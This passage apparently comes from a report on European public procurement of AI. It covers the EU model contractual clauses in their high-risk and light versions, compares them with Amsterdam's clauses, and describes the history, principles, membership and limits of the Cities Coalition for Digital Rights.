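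None of these versions is law. Under the disclaimer in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the text is a working document that does not reflect the Commission's official position, and anyone who uses it bears full responsibility. The AI Act applies regardless of what the parties sign. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, as Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains. According to the commentary, the clauses were meant to bridge the period until the Act applies in full. A contract could still be useful after that, because it gives the buyer its own claim against the supplier.

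### What the high-risk version requires

High-risk systems include some used in recruitment and personnel management, medical devices and certain biometric systems, to take the examples the law firm Baker McKenzie gives. After the definitions in article 1, the supplier's duties are as follows:

- **Risk and data (articles 2–3).** The supplier runs a risk management system throughout the contract. Before delivery, it tests the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and does so in the buyer's own environment if asked. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the place where the buyer will use the system.
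- **Records (articles 4–6).** The supplier hands over technical documentation and instructions, builds in automatic logs, and makes the system transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output.
- **Control and performance (articles 7–8).** Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure.
- **Compliance (articles 9–13).** The supplier sets up a quality management system, carries out a conformity assessment before delivery and after any substantial modification, and immediately corrects any failure to comply. Help with the buyer's assessment of effects on fundamental rights is optional.
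- **Explanation (article 14, optional).** The supplier helps the buyer explain the system's role in a decision to the person concerned.
- **Data rights (articles 15–18).** The buyer holds the rights in its own data, the supplier keeps those in its data, and each covers certain legal claims against the other.
- **Register, audit and costs (articles 19–21).** The buyer can audit the supplier every year and publish the conclusions. Help with a public register is optional.

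Articles 2 to 8 largely follow the AI Act and are much more detailed than anything in the Amsterdam clauses. Amsterdam's influence is clearest in the articles on explanation, data rights, the register and audits. The audit article repeats the Amsterdam drafting error by requiring repairs only when the supplier breaches "this article". The error does less harm here because article 13 separately requires the supplier to correct any failure to meet the clauses.

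The supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable (article 2) and carries out the conformity assessment itself (article 11). The buyer can audit this work but, unlike Bergen op Zoom, cannot order extra measures. A welfare office and a software company could reasonably disagree about how many wrongly flagged claimants are acceptable. If the office hasn't set a figure in the contract, the supplier's view is likely to prevail.

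### The light version and the comparison

The light version has 15 articles instead of 21. Its Dutch translation, the European Commission's *Modelcontractbepalingen voor overheidsopdrachten op het gebied van AI zonder hoog risico* (2025), keeps most of the rules on risk, data, documentation, oversight and accuracy. It has no articles on quality management, conformity assessment, registers or audits, but the supplier must still provide proof of compliance on request.

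Oddly, the light version does more for individuals by default than the high-risk version. It requires the supplier to help the buyer explain decisions and to cooperate in a fundamental rights assessment, while the high-risk version makes both duties optional. The drafters may have relied on the AI Act, which gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation. But the public body using the system must provide that explanation, and it still needs information from the supplier to do so. Buyers of high-risk systems would therefore do well to include the optional article 14 in their contracts.

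| | Amsterdam clauses | GIBIT 2025 | EU high-risk version | EU light version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Algorithmic systems used for decisions, enforcement or fraud investigations | All algorithmic systems, with extra rules for AI | Systems the parties describe in an annex | Systems the parties describe in an annex |
| Source code | For audits; an independent third party can examine it instead | Not mentioned in articles 13 and 14 | Optional, as part of an explanation | Optional, as part of an explanation |
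| Audit | Once a year | Yes, including the models and underlying data | Once a year or after a substantial modification | No separate right |
| Explanation to individuals | Standard | Standard, but the buyer may not pass on trade secrets | Optional | Standard |
| Supplier's use of the buyer's data | Only for the contract, with possible exceptions for new data | Allowed for product improvement, under conditions | Only for the contract, unless an annex allows more | Only for the contract, unless an annex allows more |

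The EU versions can also cover an algorithmic system that does not count as AI under the Act, if the annex lists it. A city could use the clauses when buying a simple scoring program.

The EU clauses have weaker safeguards for source code than the Amsterdam clauses. An optional EU provision includes source code in the duty to explain, and lets the buyer disclose the information as far as necessary to inform the people affected. Unlike Amsterdam's audit rule, the option has no independent examiner and no confidentiality rule of its own. Suppliers will probably resist it, and a buyer that drops it under pressure loses its only express right to the code. In the high-risk version, the buyer could still ask for the code in an audit, where the supplier must provide "all information required".

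The supplier must also hand over its own datasets and those of third parties on request, unless the parties agree otherwise in an annex. A company that licenses its training data from others may have no right to share it. The light version lacks the high-risk version's article on costs, so the main contract should settle who pays when a resident asks for an explanation.

### Do buyers get enough help?

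In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor". Sanchez-Graells argues that it does little more than tighten the references to the AI Act and clarify marginal points, and that the commentary explains hardly anything about how to put the clauses into practice or fit them into the rest of a contract.

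The text supports some of this. The definition of a system's intended purpose still refers to Annex B, which covers datasets, although the purpose belongs in Annex A. More seriously, the annexes leave the hardest work to buyers. Annex G, on accuracy, consists of a single instruction to describe the required levels. The annexes on transparency and human oversight are almost as bare, though the one on security lists types of attack to consider. A buyer that doesn't already know what error rate to demand from a fraud model will get no help from the clauses.

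The commentary partly answers the criticism. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* explains that the clauses form a schedule to a larger agreement and leave payment, liability and intellectual property mostly to that agreement. The commentary also helps with choosing a version. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* quotes its recommendation to use the light version for systems outside the high-risk category that could still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The commentary can't supply an error rate for every public service, but a few completed annexes for common purchases would have helped a lot.

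Baker McKenzie also criticized the earlier draft, which it thought rested on questionable assumptions. It advised using the clauses with caution because they did not fully address even the risks under the AI Act. The Oregon State Bar's guide warns instead that even the light version may be excessive, for example for a tool that writes marketing copy for staff to check.

There is little evidence of how the clauses perform in use. The Public Buyers Community's *EU model contractual AI clauses* offered the 2023 version for pilot purchases and left buyers to judge whether each part was sufficient and proportionate. Trowers & Hamlins reports that feedback from the pilot was used in the update, and that the commentary explains how buyers can report their own cases. No published account seems to name a tender that used the clauses and describe what happened. The Oregon guide calls them "battle-tested"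 but doesn't cite any purchase that used them.

Other drafters have used the EU clauses. PIANOo, the Dutch government's procurement advice centre, published *AI-module hoog risico bij modelovereenkomst ARBIT-2022* (2024), a high-risk AI module for central government's standard IT contract. Its wording on risk management closely follows the EU clauses, including the supplier's duty to keep the documentation up to date and send the buyer each new version without delay.

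## The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights

Contract terms apply to the companies that sell to a city. To influence other city governments, Amsterdam helped set up the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, whose members endorse a declaration of five principles on human rights and digital technology. The coalition is older than the Amsterdam clauses and relies on persuasion.

### The launch in Barcelona

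The chief technology officers of the three founding cities launched the coalition in mid-November 2018, during the Smart City Expo World Congress in Barcelona. They were Ger Baron of Amsterdam, Francesca Bria of Barcelona and, on an interim basis, Alby Bocanegra of New York. *Make digital rights as basic as human rights, say CTOs* (Andrews, 2018) reports that they hoped to expand the coalition to 100 cities. Each city already had its own programme. Amsterdam's, published that June, included a proposed ban on tracking people through their phones' Wi-Fi signals.

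UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for towns and cities, worked with the three founders from the start. OASC's *Global Coalition To Protect Digital Rights Launched In Barcelona* (2018) also lists two city networks as supporters, Eurocities and Open & Agile Smart Cities. By the following spring, the UN human rights office and United Cities and Local Governments, a world association of local authorities, had joined them. The founders held weekly calls with most of these partners.

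*People-Centered Smart Cities* (Calzada, Pérez-Batlle and Batlle-Montserrat, 2021) gives UN-Habitat more credit, describing the declaration as a direct outcome of its advocacy. Calzada was also a senior adviser to UN-Habitat. Reports from the time of the launch present the declaration as the cities' initiative, which seems more likely.

### What the declaration asks for

Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *Our Principles & Declaration* calls the five principles "evolving" and mostly describes what everyone should have, leaving each city to work out what it must do:

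1. Universal and equal access to the internet, and digital literacy. Residents should be able to afford a connection and have the skills to use it.
2. Privacy, data protection and security. Residents should know what happens to their data, who uses them and why, in the street as well as online.
3. Transparency, accountability, and non-discrimination of data, content and algorithms. Residents should get understandable and accurate information about the systems that affect their lives, and be able to question and change unfair ones.
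4. Participatory democracy, diversity and inclusion. Residents should help shape the technology designed for them, with data and digital infrastructure managed as a common good, an idea also found in Tada.
5. Open and ethical digital service standards. A city should set its own technological agenda, and people should be able to use the technologies they prefer.

The third principle is closest to the Amsterdam clauses. A city can provide the information this principle requires by keeping a public register of algorithms and explaining individual decisions. The clauses require the supplier to help with both.

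The demand that people should be able to "question and change" unfair systems goes further than a right to an explanation. A resident who receives a good explanation of a parking fine can object to the fine, but the software will treat the next driver the same way. To change the software, an official has to notice that several objections have the same cause, and the city needs the power to alter the model or make the supplier do so. The declaration doesn't specify who should have that job or how to decide that a system is discriminatory.

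"Content" appears in the principle's title but not in its explanation. The declaration opens with complaints about censorship and about harassment on social media, problems a city government can do little about.

### Joining, and who does the work

According to Global Cities Hub's *Cities Coalition for Digital Rights*, applicants to the coalition must have made a clear political commitment to digital rights and show that they are developing policies to protect those rights. The coalition also has a checklist of suitable actions, including requiring open standards in procurement, which makes it easier to change suppliers.

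In early 2023 the coalition sent its members a draft with more definite terms, Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *CC4DR City-Members' Commitment Package* (2023). It warned that without reorganisation the network's future was "not assured". Under the draft, an "observing" member would:

- sign the declaration and give a technology or data office a mandate for digital rights
- assess its whole administration with the coalition's questionnaire
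- carry out at least two local digital-rights projects
- name a contact person and attend the annual meetings

A "leading" member would take on at least two further tasks, such as lending a staff member for eight hours a week or running a regional chapter. A board of five to nine cities would set strategy and decide on new applications. The founders no longer had a special role.

Members paid no fee. Barcelona supplied one person for 15 to 20 hours a week and Amsterdam another for 10 to 16. Together this was less than one full-time post for a network of about fifty members. Partner organisations helped with events and projects, and Amsterdam or Barcelona had paid for some things, such as the website.

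Under the draft, each city would fill in the questionnaire itself, with no outside check on its compliance, and decide whether to show the results to its politicians. The draft set no penalty for a member that did nothing. It is unclear how many of these terms the members adopted, but the coalition's *CC4DR presented its Global Package for Digital Human Rights in cities* (2023) announced three of the services proposed in the draft: a think tank, a training academy and a "lab" where cities get help with a local problem.

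### From three cities to sixty

On 28 March 2019 the founders and their partners began a campaign to recruit 100 cities in 100 days. UN-Habitat (2019) reported that 22 cities had joined the original three, though it named only 19 of them. Four days later, Andrews (2019) gave a total of 26 in *Twenty-six cities sign up to protect digital rights*. The 100 days ended in early July, and UN-Habitat (2020) counted 45 cities the following January.

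Growth then slowed. Barcelona counted "over 50" members in May 2020, Calzada and colleagues' article of November 2021 gave 49, and the number was again over 50 in October 2023. Bordeaux Métropole (2025), the authority for the Bordeaux urban area, reported more than 60 members in April 2025, and Bordeaux Métropole (2026) gave the same figure in June 2026. All these counts are well below the coalition's target of 100.

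UN-Habitat's March 2019 list included Moscow, but the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights' *Statement on the suspension of Moscow's membership* (2022) dates the city's entry to November 2019. Perhaps Moscow announced its support in the spring and completed the formalities later. Membership brought the city useful publicity. When details of its projects appeared on the coalition's website, the trade outlet Smart Cities World Forums ran the headline "Cities Coalition for Digital Rights endorses Smart Moscow".

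Barcelona and Amsterdam, which then managed the coalition, announced Moscow's suspension in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and closed independent Russian media. In their statement, they argued that freedom of expression and democracy could no longer be upheld. They did not discuss how Moscow's city government used technology, so the suspension is poor evidence that the coalition reviews its members' conduct.

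### The founders and Bordeaux

All three founders were still members in June 2026, and all had been active in the year before the coalition's June 2025 meeting in Porto. According to the coalition's *Cities shaping their digital rights future at the CC4DR Annual Meeting 2025* (2025), Amsterdam and Barcelona led mentoring on digital democracy, Barcelona led a workshop on AI policy, and New York and Toronto led a survey of how cities govern AI. Amsterdam also presented its ethical leaflet in Porto. There is less evidence of what the founders have done for the coalition in 2026.

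Other cities now do much of the organising. Bordeaux, Helsinki and Porto coordinated the December 2025 edition of the International Digital Rights Days, the coalition's most visible activity. The coalition's *Cities unite to defend human rights in the digital age* (2025) describes a webinar for city staff in Helsinki, an exhibition in Leipzig, a data festival in Bordeaux and an evening of rap and spoken word by young people in The Hague. The third edition is due on 10 and 11 December 2026. The coalition also publishes short policy briefs and speaks for cities at conferences and to EU institutions.

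On 26 June 2026 the Bordeaux council agreed to turn the coalition into an association under French law, with its seat in Bordeaux. Until then it had been an informal network that could not sign agreements, collect money or spend it in its own name. With enough contributions from members, the association could hire permanent staff. Bordeaux pledged €7,000 for 2026 and put forward one of its councillors, Emmanuel Sallaberry, for president.

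### Rules for pandemic technology

In May 2020, as governments were introducing contact-tracing apps, the coalition published ten principles for technology used against Covid-19. According to Barcelona City Council's *Global declaration to safeguard digital rights in the use of technology* (2020), Barcelona proposed the principles and ten other cities, including Amsterdam and New York, contributed.

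The principles called for cities to use the technology and its data only for the crisis, and to stop using it and delete all personal data once the risk had become insignificant. Nobody was to force people to take part or reward them for it, and the code had to be open to audit. In *Digital rights in the Covid-19 era* (Bachelet Jeria, Mohd Sharif and colleagues), the heads of four supporting organisations backed the recommendations.

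It is hard to find a city that changed its plans because of them. When Calzada and colleagues asked 13 members that November what they had done about the pandemic, Toronto mentioned free Wi-Fi for residents on low incomes, Portland mentioned giving devices to families, and Amsterdam mentioned a task force on digital rights. The task force is closest to the declaration's subject, but Amsterdam did not connect the two in its answer. No city reported withdrawing an app or deleting data.

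### The guide for local governments

The coalition's most substantial publication is *Mainstreaming human rights in the digital transformation of cities*, a guide by Schaeffer Nonose and Jansen that it launched with UN-Habitat in November 2022. The guide divides the work into foundations (a public commitment to certain values), structures (the offices and procedures that carry it out) and tools (methods for particular problems).

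The structures consist of 15 mechanisms, including a team whose main task is digital rights, an office where residents can seek a remedy, a collection of human rights assessments for new projects, and an annual report. Mechanism 12 concerns procurement and offers Amsterdam's contract terms as an example of how to learn which data an algorithm uses and what assumptions its makers chose. This presented the clauses to cities far beyond the Netherlands, but it was not an outside endorsement, because Jansen, one of the two principal authors, led Amsterdam's work on digital rights and ethics while coordinating the coalition.

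Four cities tried out the framework behind the guide in 2022. According to the news list of the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, Dublin worked on learning modules, Sofia on an assessment and a strategy document, Tirana on awareness among officials, and Brussels on a policy document. Brussels launched a digital rights charter in October 2023. The coalition probably contributed to it, since the Brussels pilot was about defining such a document. The news list contains no evidence that Brussels then changed how it bought or used software.

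### Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki belonged to the coalition's working group on ethical AI and drew up a memorandum on the subject. It set four goals: common definitions and understandable explanations of AI, fair and inclusive use, contract terms that bind suppliers, and an open register of the AI each city uses.

The memorandum was to last two years, and either city could leave with thirty days' notice. It provided no money and created no enforceable obligations. The published copy has no signatures or dates, although it names the two officials who were to sign.

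Amsterdam achieved two of the goals in 2020 with its algorithm register and the clauses. It is unclear how much Helsinki's involvement helped, since work on the clauses had begun in 2019, though both cities contributed to the 2020 position paper. Within the coalition, the idea of a register has spread further than the contract terms. According to the coalition's news list, nine European cities set a common standard for algorithm registers in January 2023.

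Amsterdam also founded the Global Observatory of Urban Artificial Intelligence with Barcelona and CIDOB, a Barcelona research centre for international affairs. The observatory collects cities' AI policies and looks for obstacles to trustworthy AI.

### What thirteen members put first

Calzada and colleagues carried out the main academic study of the coalition. They describe it as action research, meaning they developed it with the people they were studying. In November 2020, representatives of 13 of the 49 member cities, including Amsterdam, answered a 27-item questionnaire. The researchers chose these cities because they had actively run that year's general assembly.

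When asked to rank the five principles, the cities overall put internet access and digital literacy first and the third principle, on transparency and algorithms, last. In a separate question about priority areas, they ranked digital inclusion first and accountable decision-making in AI last.

The timing probably affected this, since schools had moved online and 11 of the 13 cities said the pandemic had changed their priorities. But several described problems that the third principle is meant to address. San Antonio struggled to understand the algorithms in technology it bought, Porto complained that providers were not transparent, and Amsterdam's main obstacle was "understanding what you are implementing". Five cities expected serious opposition from residents to AI in public services, and another five did not know what to expect.

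The researchers concluded that the cities' projects varied widely but followed common patterns, and that the coalition was a growing cooperative network in which cities learn from each other. They also found that the cities considered public-sector AI highly controversial, with many unknown risks.

The study is more useful as a record of what committed officials thought than as evidence of the coalition's effects. The sample left out the less active members, and the cities described themselves. Pérez-Batlle and Batlle-Montserrat both worked for Barcelona City Council and were responsible for its part in the coalition. The article states these roles but declares no potential conflict of interest.

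### A promise without a sanction

A city can endorse the declaration without changing how it buys software. Residents can't sue a city for breaking the declaration's principles, and other members have no agreed procedure for complaining. The declaration's wording also makes it easier for a city to carry on as before. Calzada and colleagues cite Karppinen and Puukko, who find the concept of digital rights "vague and malleable".

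Karppinen and Puukko also think that initiatives like this one can gradually turn principles into institutions, and the coalition's defenders can point to some practical results. An official in a small administration can use the guide's list of mechanisms, copy another city's register or ask a colleague in Barcelona for advice. That is a reasonable achievement for a coalition with two part-time posts. Few cities would have joined in 2018 if membership had required inspections, and the cities that most needed them would presumably have stayed out.

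Still, tools mainly help cities that already want to use them. Even among the 13 active members, officials reported less political support for working within the network than for protecting digital rights in their own cities. The guide contains a partial remedy in mechanism 13, a yearly report on human rights and technology that the city council can debate. The 2023 draft did not make that report a condition of membership.
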